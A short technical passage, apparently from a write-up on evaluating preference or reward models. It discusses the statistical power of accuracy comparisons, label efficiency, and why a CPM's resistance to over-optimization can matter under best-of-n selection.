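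If the two models predict different winners for a quarter of the test comparisons, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.8 points, so the test can detect a gap of about 2 points. Comparing the model with fitted weights to models that need no labels shows how much fitting improves accuracy. If the unweighted average gets 68% and the model with fitted weights never exceeds 70%, even thousands of labels add at most 2 points.

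The developer should also repeat the comparison with best-of-n selection, because the standard model may overtake the CPM at a different number of labelled comparisons. The CPM is more resistant to over-optimization, so a developer who plans to optimize heavily against the scores might prefer it even after the standard model has become slightly more accurate.
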